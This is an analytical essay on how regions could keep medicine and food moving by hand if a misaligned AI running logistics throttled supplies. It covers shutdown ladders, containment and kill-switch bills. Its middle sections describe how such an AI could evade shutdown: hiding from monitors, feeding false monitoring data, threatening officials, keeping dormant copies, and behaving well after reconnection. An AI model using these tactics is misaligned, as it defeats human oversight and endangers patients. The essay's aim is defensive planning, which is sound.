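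The most closely reported food outage of 2026 was at Albert Heijn, the largest Dutch supermarket chain. Its parent company, Ahold Delhaize, detected suspicious activity in October and took systems offline in Europe and the United States. On Monday 12 October, work stopped completely at some of Albert Heijn's six Dutch distribution centres. Several were running again on Tuesday, as Gore-Langton reported. By Thursday the chain had fully resumed regular deliveries to its shops (Nieuws.nl's *Albert Heijn hervat reguliere leveringen aan winkels* (2026)). Hart van Nederland's *Ook vrijdag nog lege schappen bij Albert Heijn na cyberincident* (2026) reported that there were still gaps on the fruit, meat and dairy shelves on Friday, and that an employee in Tilburg said filling the shelves simply took time.

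The reports describe a quick restart of the software and no deliveries run by hand, so this was not a success for manual fallback. At the centres that stopped, the manual ceiling on that Monday may have been close to zero. People could still buy food because the shops stayed open with the stock they had and the Netherlands has other supermarkets. The company's American chains also kept their shops open. Three of them sent customers who wanted deliveries to outside services such as Instacart, as Topping (2026) reports in *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast*. The invented region has only one distributor, so people there could not switch to another supplier.

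The best-documented case involving medical supplies in 2026 is the attack on Stryker, an American company that makes implants and hospital equipment. On 11 March, attackers wiped data from its computers, including 40,000 laptops, and disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Four days later, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) told hospitals that sales staff would take replacement orders by hand "where that option exists". Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But some patients who were waiting for personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. These implants are made from each patient's data, so hospitals can't keep them in stock as they do standard ones.

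According to MarketBeat's *Stryker Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), Stryker's production stopped for almost three weeks, and operations were back in the first week of April. MedTech Dive reports that quarterly sales were $6 billion, about $317 million below analysts' expectations. If the whole gap fell in the three weeks between the attack and the end of the quarter, Stryker still made nearly 80% of the sales expected for those weeks.

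Much of that 80% probably came from stock, because a company can't sell at four-fifths of its normal rate for long while its factories are making little or nothing. In a short outage, sales from stock are very hard to tell apart from what people could keep up by hand, which is the main reason to be careful with every percentage in the table.

Two other companies published slightly more useful figures. In 2017, malware destroyed most of the computer network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Its chairman later said that volumes fell by only 20% during the ten days staff took to rebuild the network. Staff took bookings through personal email accounts and messaging apps. At some of Maersk's port terminals, though, the gates could not process lorries, so drivers queued outside with containers they could not deliver.

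The Japanese drinks company Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems at the end of September 2025 and went back to taking orders by telephone and fax. Its domestic beer sales in October were above 90% of the previous October's, while its soft drink sales were about 60%. Asahi had concentrated on a few main products, which probably explains part of the gap. Existing stocks matter less over a whole month, so these are perhaps the best available figures for a consumer supply chain working largely by hand. They suggest that a determined company can deliver well over half its normal volume, at least if it is willing to drop less important products.

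Operators should be able to maintain even more of their normal supply when only billing fails. The Change Healthcare outage of 2024 left 33,000 pharmacies unable to submit insurance claims, according to the venture capital firm Team8 (2026), but the medicines were still on the shelves. Team8 also claims that nobody remembered how to use any manual processes, which is an exaggeration, since military pharmacists filled prescriptions by hand throughout the outage. A pharmacy that hands out medicine on credit can keep going until it has to pay its own wholesaler. Governments could extend that period by guaranteeing the payments, which is much easier than rebuilding a warehouse.

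In five of the seven cases in the table, the company disconnected its own systems, usually before it knew how far the attackers had got. *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Ahold Delhaize, one of the five, expects the incident to reduce its fourth-quarter sales by €200 to €250 million. That is around 1% of its sales in a typical quarter. Its chief executive said afterwards that the investigation had shown the decision to disconnect was right (Ahold Delhaize, 2026). This is fairly good evidence that managers will disconnect at considerable cost once they believe somebody hostile is inside. However, all five companies knew they were dealing with an intruder, rather than with a system they had bought, relied on and still half trusted.

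### What lowers the manual ceiling

The simplest cause is too few people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the region's medicine wholesaler normally ships 10,000 order lines a day and that one person with a paper list can pick 150. Forty pickers could then ship 6,000 lines, or 60% of normal, and twenty could ship 30%. Overtime would raise both figures for a week or two, until people got tired or ill. Stryker had an advantage here because its sales staff already visited hospitals and could carry orders.

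Having staff isn't enough if they can't work without the company's systems. When Boston Scientific, another maker of medical devices, lost access to its systems in August 2026, its plant in Cork sent the day shift home, and two other Irish plants told workers not to come in. The disruption affected more than 7,000 employees, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations* (2026). Making medical devices involves keeping detailed records of every batch, so staff may not realistically have been able to work from memory.

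Skills disappear more slowly than staff, and managers are less likely to notice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Companies automate routine work and leave people to take over when the automation fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and the better the automation works, the less practice they get. They also have to handle the hardest problems, the ones the automation couldn't. SciTechDaily similarly argues that companies in the food supply chain treat manual procedures as a cost, gradually drop them, and then stop training people to override the system.

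Norsk Hydro could still call on its retired workers. Ten years after a company automates, many of the people who did the job before are still around, but after thirty years most are gone, and a new company may never have employed any. This suggests that the most a company can do manually will fall for some time after it automates, even if it changes nothing else, though how fast is unknown.

Local controls can help operators a lot after they disconnect. Stryker's surgical robot, used for hip and knee replacements, doesn't connect to the company's network, and staff could carry a patient's plan to the machine on a disc. The company's system for counting surgical sponges can work without a wireless connection for up to 30 days, with fewer features. Hospitals could therefore keep using equipment they already had while the manufacturer was in serious trouble. The Ukrainian crews also benefited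 from local controls. Designers often remove such controls for sensible reasons, such as saving money or preventing dangerous adjustments on site, and the loss goes unnoticed until the network is down.

Operators may also be unable to find or release their stock. A modern warehouse may put each pallet wherever there is space and record its location only in a database, so workers without the database have to search. Food may also need digital approval before anyone can sell, insure or transport it. SciTechDaily describes loaded lorries standing still because their release codes don't work, though it presents this as a stress test rather than something that has happened on a large scale. But JBS meat plants stopped in 2021 with animals and staff present, and Maersk's containers sat outside terminals because the gates weren't working.

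Operators who lose their software can lose track of people as well as goods. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The American airline Delta had aircraft and crews, but its software no longer showed where each crew was. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines recovered faster. Its managers couldn't match crews to aircraft by hand because there were too many crews and the rules on working hours were too complicated.

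The scarcest resource limits how much an operator can supply. A wholesaler with enough pickers for 80% of normal supply, vans for 70% and usable stock records for 30% will ship about 30%. Hiring drivers wouldn't help, but a printed list of where everything is might more than double its output. Planners who want to increase supply therefore need to know which shortage is limiting it, and the only reliable way to find out is to try working without the software.

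### Why an AI might be harder to recover from

In all of these cases the attackers put up little resistance to the recovery. Ransomware gangs generally encrypt the files, send a demand and wait. The Ukrainian attackers went further by flooding a utility's telephone lines so that customers couldn't report outages. After a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016, the security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had wanted manual restoration to damage the equipment. That part of the plan failed, but it shows that somebody had already thought about targeting the repair crew. A misaligned AI that had run the utility for years would know the recovery plan in detail, and it might still have a way back in after the operators disconnected it.

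The companies also had a lot of help. Stryker worked with outside security specialists, the FBI and several government departments, and Ahold Delhaize brought in outside experts. Customers could also buy from other suppliers. Market of Choice had decided years earlier to buy no more than 30 to 35% of its goods from any one distributor, and had built its own distribution system. Even hospitals rely on other hospitals nearby. After a cyberattack in October 2026, a small hospital in Nebraska worked on paper and kept its emergency room open, but it diverted critical patients to other hospitals (DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026)), which could take them because their computers still worked.

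An AI that ran many companies could disrupt them all at once, and few past cases resemble this. In November 2024, ransomware at the software supplier Blue Yonder disrupted several of its customers at the same time. Starbucks shops went back to scheduling staff on paper, and the British supermarket Morrisons used backup processes to keep goods moving. But Morrisons' suppliers said they couldn't fulfil deliveries, according to ASIS's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. A company's backup process is of limited use if its suppliers don't have one.

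In a more serious case, Ireland's national health service shut down all of its IT systems in May 2021 after a ransomware attack, and hospitals across the country switched to pen and paper. They cancelled many appointments but kept treating emergencies throughout. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, apparently without payment, but restoring nearly all the systems still took about four months. Since recovery took that long even with the key, a repair time of several months against an uncooperative AI does not seem pessimistic.

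The evidence also has more ordinary weaknesses. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which have investors to reassure. Large companies appear in the news more often than small ones and probably have better recovery plans. The outages were mostly short, so they provide little evidence about the third month of working by hand, when people have used up their overtime and machines need parts that someone has to order. Most of the companies also got their old software back, whereas operators who had disconnected a misaligned AI would presumably not want to reinstall it and would have to find something else.

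The published figures could underestimate what people would manage if they had to, and there is no good way to tell by how much. Colonial, UNFI and Ahold Delhaize all expected to have their systems back soon, so restarting the software was a better use of people's time than building up a manual service. A region that expected to be without its software for six months would hire people, offer fewer kinds of goods and let rules lapse. Asahi's beer sales give some indication of what those measures can achieve.

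### Keeping the ability to work by hand

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, that AI is becoming essential to running the American electricity grid, transport and communications. They expect it to gradually displace human workers, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications.

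Their main historical comparison is with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting security problems ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the same thing is happening now with more at stake, and that governments and companies should act before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. The study concerns AI failures in general, of which a hostile AI would be an extreme case. Their concern about displaced workers is a forecast, but it fits what happened at the companies above, where those that coped had people who could still do the work.

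In December 2025, security agencies from the United States and six allied countries published guidance on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. According to Utility Dive, one of its four principles concerns operational fail-safes. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026 after meetings with nearly 70 participants. The paper recommends making operational resilience a central aim of American policy on AI security. The coalition's members have an interest in selling such resilience.

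An older proposal may be more useful than either. In 2024, PCAST, the council that advises the US president on science and technology, recommended performance goals under which the government would define the minimum acceptable delivery of each essential service. Nobody can say whether a utility's manual fallback is big enough until such a minimum exists. A regulator could then ask the utility to demonstrate that its fallback meets it.

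Drills can show how well operators cope without their systems, but many test the wrong thing. In a tabletop exercise, managers only discuss what they would do. This can reveal that two departments planned to use the same vans, but not that a crane has no local controls or that the only person who knows the paper forms has retired. To find problems like these, operators have to disconnect the software and make real deliveries. In November 2018, the American military research agency DARPA ran an unusually demanding drill of this kind on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Utility crews had to restart a dead electricity grid while hackers kept attacking it.

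There is little evidence on how much drills help. No one seems to have compared whether warehouses that work by hand one weekend a year recover faster than those that don't, or by how much. The case for drills rests mainly on common sense and on places like Ukraine, where people recovered quickly by doing work they already knew. Drills probably do help, but a government would have very little evidence for deciding between paying for drills and paying for larger stocks.

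Paper records are cheap, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies in 2025 to keep their recovery plans on paper. A plan stored only on the company's network is of little use when that network is down. For supplies, a regular printout of what is in stock, where it is and who needs it is more valuable. The list goes out of date quickly unless staff write down each sale. If a pharmacy sells four boxes of insulin a day, its list will be wrong by twenty boxes after five days. Staff also need to check the list against the shelves while the software is still running, because the printout will repeat any false entries in the software's records.

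Retaining local controls costs more, and it is much cheaper to do when a building is new. The designers of an automated warehouse can leave aisles wide enough for a person, or fit the cranes with hand controls that don't depend on the central software. Adding either later may mean closing the building. An operator also has to make sure that the manual controls work without the central software, which they can't do if they send requests to it for approval.

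All of these measures look like waste in any year when nothing goes wrong. A distributor that keeps twenty extra pickers and shuts down its software for one weekend a year has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and customers can't see the difference until both companies have an outage. Market of Choice was willing to pay for its own distribution because it would suffer the shortage itself. A wholesaler that loses a week's sales bears only part of the harm, and patients bear the rest. So companies will probably keep less manual capacity than the public would want, unless a regulator requires more or somebody pays for it.

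## Would disconnecting remove the AI or only interrupt it?

Suppose the region's medicine wholesaler finds out what its AI is doing and pulls out the network cables. Its vans can resume deliveries the next morning using printed routes. But the AI is still running in a data centre somewhere, and it still controls the electricity utility and the grocery distributor.

Arguments about unplugging AI often confuse cutting it off from one supply system with shutting it down everywhere. Operators mostly have the access to cables, switches and accounts that they need to cut it off from one system. Shutting it down everywhere would also require knowing every computer on which a copy might run. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible.

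In the invented region, the AI could respond to a local disconnection by cutting off the warehouse's electricity. Until the repair is finished, the wholesaler therefore has to protect the services the insulin supply depends on, which are power for the cold store, fuel for the vans and some way to take orders. To secure the power, either the utility has to disconnect the AI too or the warehouse needs its own generator. These measures still involve far fewer systems than removing the AI from every computer in the world.

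### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a six-step ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The final column below applies this ladder to the region.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | Likely effect on the region's supplies |
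|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The AI's developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | None |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about | Deliveries fall to what people can manage by hand |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control | All three companies lose their software at once |
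| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | As above, and the data centre's other customers lose service |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Telephones, payments and ordering may fail |
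| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad | Pharmacies and cold stores on the same lines may lose power |

Even the first step, detecting an attack, is unreliable at present. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

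Colgan and colleagues point out that the five chances to stop the AI before anyone touches the grid would not fail independently. A capable AI could persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order, and an AI that was trying to survive would work on all of these at the same time. If each chance failed a third of the time, all five would therefore fail together more often than the roughly once in 243 attempts expected from independent failures.

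The ladder is meant for stopping an AI, so none of its steps quite fits a warehouse manager who disconnects her own building. The second step comes closest, but the developer or cloud provider takes that step. The manager doesn't have to find the AI's other copies or know all of its passwords, as long as no remaining copy or password lets the AI send commands to her equipment.

Governments are in a worse position than the manager. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut off an escaped AI's electricity both quickly and lawfully. If the private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a lawful order might not work, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating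 on who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how to stop it.

This finding covers only American authority over the places where American frontier models run. Colgan and colleagues leave out international coordination and controls built into the models. They also assume a middling emergency, in which a moderately dangerous AI runs on hardware that people can identify. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if the AI threatened civilisation. If the AI could move to new computers faster than people could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably fail whatever the law allowed.

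Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which applies the term to situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary system failures, where officials can order the system's owner to act. The region's AI fits both descriptions. Nobody controls it, but three companies with known addresses own the equipment it uses to restrict supplies, and a court could order each of them to disconnect it. That should be easier than chasing an agent that has broken into hundreds of organisations, the example Colgan and colleagues use.

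Planning for any of this seems thin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants said that the United States lacked the plans and capabilities to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure. These are opinions from two-hour games, but it would be odd for people in that position to overlook a good plan if one existed.

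### Why some systems are hard to unplug

The author whom policymakers asked about unplugging AI answered with six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- **Rapidity:** it gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people don't notice its power or its harmful aims until too late.
- **Robustness:** it has spare parts or copies, so no single failure stops it.
- **Dependence:** removing it would damage other things that people value.
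- **Defence:** it can protect itself, for example with weapons, propaganda or legal rights.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows.

A system with enough of any one of these can be very hard to unplug. The author expected dependence to cause trouble first, perhaps as much through emotional attachment to AI systems as through economic need.

The region's AI would be robust from the start, and people would depend on it, because customers pay for a system they can rely on. Engineers give an important system standby servers and a second data centre so that a fire or power cut won't stop deliveries. When one server fails, another takes over automatically, so the AI would keep running if an operator switched off only the first.

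The AI might run on hundreds of servers, but its commands may reach the warehouse through only two or three network links. Cutting all of those links would block the commands however many copies of the AI exist. To do this, operators need to know where every link is, including any that a supplier installed for maintenance. They can find this out in advance without knowing anything about AI.

Using the same AI at all three companies creates another kind of redundancy. If the wholesaler disconnects its copy, the copies at the utility and the grocery distributor keep running and can still pressure the wholesaler's staff. Using three unrelated systems would reduce this danger, but they would cost more to maintain and, if they were similar, might still misbehave in similar ways.

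Dependence makes it harder to agree on a shutdown. If only the medicine supply is under attack, the grocery distributor has the same reason to delay as the well-supplied towns. The three companies could agree beforehand to all disconnect if any one does. That would stop the AI from dealing with them one at a time, but a false alarm at the wholesaler would then disrupt food and electricity as well. An agreement covering only the utility and the wholesaler might work better, because the cold store depends far more on the utility than on the grocery distributor.

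### Containing the AI and neutralising it

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment from threat neutralisation. Containment stops the incident by taking away the infrastructure the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The AI may survive, either dormant or still running somewhere it can do little harm. Neutralisation eliminates the threat, and Gruetzemacher argues that it has to come before anyone relaxes containment, because otherwise the original situation returns. A hostile AI might have left dormant copies on other devices, or it might persuade somebody to let it back in. It would also have learned from its first failure.

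Reconnecting too early would waste the region's stock as well as time. Take the earlier example, in which the minimum need is 60% of normal supply, people can deliver at most 50% by hand, and the region starts with ten days' supply in stock. That stock lasts until about day 85. Suppose engineers reconnect the old software on day 40 and the AI immediately resumes the restriction. By then, 4.5 days' supply is left. If operators disconnect again and need another ten days to get manual deliveries up to 50%, they use a further 2.5 days' supply. The remaining 2 last another 20 days, so serious harm begins 30 days into the second disconnection, compared with about 85 days if the first had continued.

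An AI could do better by waiting before it throttled supplies again. If it delivered everything on time for six months after reconnection, the region would refill its stocks, but the wholesaler would also send its temporary pickers home and throw away the paper forms. Some managers would start to wonder whether the AI had ever been the problem. On-time delivery after reconnection is therefore poor evidence that the AI has gone.

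Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give them nearly complete confidence that it is gone, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has approached an existential scale. That may be right for a whole country, but for one wholesaler, new computers are a large but ordinary purchase, and software it can trust is harder to find.

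A clean rebuild starts with computers that the AI has never controlled or that engineers have completely wiped. The software has to come from another supplier or from copies that the AI had no chance to alter. If the AI has run the company for five years, the last trustworthy copy may be that old. If the AI also wrote the company's other programs, engineers have to suspect those too. Staff then issue new passwords and cancel the old ones, including any that belong to suppliers.

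Staff also have to count the stock again, so that false entries don't carry over into the new system. For the first few weeks, the system should only suggest orders and routes, and a dispatcher should check them before a van leaves. The wholesaler can then connect one depot at a time and keep the manual service going until the last depot has worked for a while.

The replacement doesn't have to be as capable as the AI. A spreadsheet that applied the simple reorder formula to a few hundred essential medicines would order too much of some and too little of others. But it might raise supply from 50% of normal to 60%, which in this example is enough to end the serious harm. The wholesaler also only needs to know that its own new system is clean and will stay clean, which is much easier to check than whether the AI has disappeared from the rest of the world.

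### What a broad shutdown would cost

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures seriously restrict infrastructure, such as by cutting networks or shutting down cloud regions. Class 2 measures are widespread emergency shutdowns of power and production, which would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies. He proposes using each class only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would.

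Gruetzemacher expects even a few days of sustained disruption to cause tremendous shocks because supply chains rely so heavily on digital systems, though he acknowledges that nothing similar has happened before. In the invented region, with the same 60% minimum need and ten-day stock, the stock would never run out if only the wholesaler disconnected and people could deliver 60% of the medicine by hand. But if the government shut down every network in the region, pharmacies couldn't phone in their orders and drivers couldn't pay for fuel by card. If this lowered manual deliveries to 40%, the stock would run out on day 45, and the government would have caused the shortage that the AI was threatening.

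On these numbers, a network shutdown of a week or two would be tolerable, at least for medicine. It might give operators time to find and cut the AI's links to each building. The danger is that officials start one without knowing what would allow them to end it.

It is harder to stop the AI by cutting electricity, because the data centre may have generators that the pharmacies lack. If so, a blackout across the district would spoil the insulin before it stopped the AI. Disconnecting only the data centre would avoid this, if it has its own grid connection and somebody can disable the backup power.

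Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a response also favours the AI. An AI that restricted medicine to 200,000 people might never do enough damage to justify cutting off networks that millions of others use. It could keep the harm just below the level it expected to trigger a shutdown. Threatening a broad shutdown is a weak answer to selective throttling because the AI can reasonably doubt that anyone would go through with it. A threat to disconnect it locally is more believable because that would disrupt much less.

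Preparation also makes the larger measures more believable. Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient to shutdowns, partly so that leaders will be willing to order one if necessary. He thinks this could also deter a hostile AI, which is plausible but untested. His proposals include emergency cutoffs that fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if something compromises the cutoff. In a cold store, engineers would have to make sure that the cutoff disconnects the AI but leaves the cooling running under local control, because medicines such as insulin must stay cold.

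### Stopping an AI worldwide

If the AI had spread around the world, the options would be much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

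Nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and hunter AIs (AIs built to find and disable the hostile one) are all bad options. Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. Buildings would shield many computers, but the electricity grid might be badly damaged, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of it working, because it has many alternative routes. Hunter AIs remain speculative, and people might lose control of those as well.

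We can infer little about the region from these conclusions, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres and assumes a catastrophic AI that can survive without human maintainers. The conclusions still suggest that a plan for protecting supplies shouldn't depend on first eliminating the AI everywhere.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, are more hopeful about keeping an AI out of particular systems. They argue that even a superintelligent AI is bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so engineers can build defences on those limits. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and change their encryption.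 Eventually they use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so AIvan can't work out the right one however much computing power it has.

AIvan can still try to trick Alice into handing over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion as uncertain and likely to expose the AI, and they suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. An AI with an independent 10% chance of fooling each of three people would fool all three once in a thousand attempts, on average. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because a false story that convinces one engineer has a fair chance of convincing her colleagues. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present the whole approach as a hypothesis and aim to delay and expose the AI rather than stop it with certainty.

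One published criticism is that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware got into equipment with no internet connection, and people can be manipulated into defeating shielding and encryption. The critic also doubts that governments could protect all the world's weapons, water, food and vehicles in time if AI improved quickly. He accepts that the approach, if it worked, would have the great advantage of also protecting against people who misuse AI.

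The criticism is convincing as an objection to making the whole world safe from a superintelligence, but less so as an objection to protecting one warehouse from the AI that runs it. If a worker opens a hand-operated switch that has no motor and no network connection, no software can close it again, so the AI would have to get a person to do it. Gruetzemacher proposes that restarting large energy systems should require two people to authenticate themselves physically, and the wholesaler could adopt the same rule for reconnecting its cranes. The switch would protect the equipment from the AI's commands only if someone decided to open it.

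### Kill-switch laws

Some proposals would put the switch in the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a regular signal from the authorities. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar in 2024, but countries with advanced chips would have to coordinate to build it into all of them. Such a switch might disable copies of the AI that nobody could find. But the authorities would have to distinguish the hostile AI's chips from those running hospitals and electricity grids, or they would cause the same damage as any other broad shutdown.

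The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the incidents that could trigger an order include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

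The bill has not become law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance his own AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so this doesn't show how a full vote would go.

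Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which may improve the prospects for a new bill in 2027. President Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. But AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

The House bill might not apply to the region's AI even if Congress passed it unchanged. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A specialised logistics AI could easily fall below both figures. For systems that do qualify, fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. They might persuade a reluctant developer, but they wouldn't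 help if copies were running on computers the developer didn't control.

The bill would also give companies up to 15 days to report an incident. Fresh food could run out well before then, so the region's operators would have to cut the AI off from their buildings without waiting for the federal government.

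## How much physical automation would lasting throttling need?

Even after disconnecting the AI, people would still have to get the insulin out of the medicine wholesaler's building. They may have to work the cranes that had been fetching the boxes and open doors that have locked. According to the automation reply, enough machinery would make these jobs so slow that patients would run out of insulin first. That would take far less machinery than an AI would need to survive without people, but much more than most supply chains have today.

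### Five levels of automation

| Level | What moves the goods | Can operators restore the minimum need after disconnecting? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Directed labour | People who follow the software's instructions | Yes, usually within days |
| 2. Overridable machines | Machines that people can switch to local control | Probably, if enough people know the controls |
| 3. Stranded supplies | Machines, with too few people or manual controls left to replace them | Not until they recruit people or rebuild the controls |
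| 4. Physical exclusion | Machines that also keep people out | Not until somebody gets past the machines |
| 5. Self-sufficient AI | Machines that the AI can repair and replace without people | Only by getting past the machines, and a strike no longer hurts the AI |

Workers following instructions still move most goods. Under these conditions, throttling can last a long time if nobody notices it, or if people notice but feel bound to follow instructions. It ends soon after operators openly refuse, because they already have the skills and vans to move goods themselves.

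Machines that operators can override may leave them better off. A crane under local control lifts as much as it did before, so two people who know the controls may move more than forty people with trolleys. Automation reduces the most that people can move without the AI only when they can't work the machines themselves.

Supplies are stranded when the goods are there but people can't move enough of them. Suppose the wholesaler that normally ships 10,000 order lines a day has automated and kept only 12 experienced people, who can each pick 150 lines a day by hand. Together they can ship 1,800 lines a day, or 18% of normal. If the minimum need is 60% of normal and pharmacies hold ten days' normal supply, that stock runs out on about day 24.

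The wholesaler's next step depends on the building. If it has ordinary aisles, the wholesaler can hire 56 untrained people who each pick 75 lines a day, and together with the original 12 they reach 60%. That might take a week or two. If the racks leave no room to walk, hiring won't help, and engineers have to fit hand controls or take the racks apart. If that takes 120 days, patients would go about three months without enough medicine, and the AI would have real leverage throughout.

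The AI in this example doesn't need to make chips or repair robots, so throttling could last for months well before any AI was self-sufficient. The restriction ends when the engineers finish the repair, unless operators give in first or the AI can keep spoiling the work, perhaps because it also runs the factory that makes the parts. An AI that relies on workers it directs or machines that operators can override to move supplies has no good way to defeat operators who openly defy it. To do that, it needs stranded supplies or a way to physically exclude the operators.

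### Machines and workers in late 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. China accounted for 59% of the 2025 total and the United States for about 6%, so some places will lose their manual capacity much sooner than others. But these robots mostly make things, so they affect how quickly a wholesaler can get a spare part more than whether it can load a van.

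The federation's figures for service robots are more relevant here. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that companies bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21% more than the year before. In the United States, renting these machines is now more common than buying them. A warehouse that rents its robots may have no spare parts and no one who knows how to open the casing.

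Good recent counts of automated warehouses are hard to find. The logistics company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses had no automation, and people still repeat that number, though it must be too high by now. Amazon is near the other extreme. It passed a million robots in the middle of 2025, when it had about one and a half million employees. Many of those robots carry shelves to workers, who still pick the goods.

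Driverless freight is at an earlier stage. Aurora began running lorries without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the front seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer. It planned to have hundreds of driverless lorries by the end of 2026. The United States has roughly two million heavy-lorry drivers, so hundreds of driverless lorries would make almost no difference to whether people could transport food themselves.

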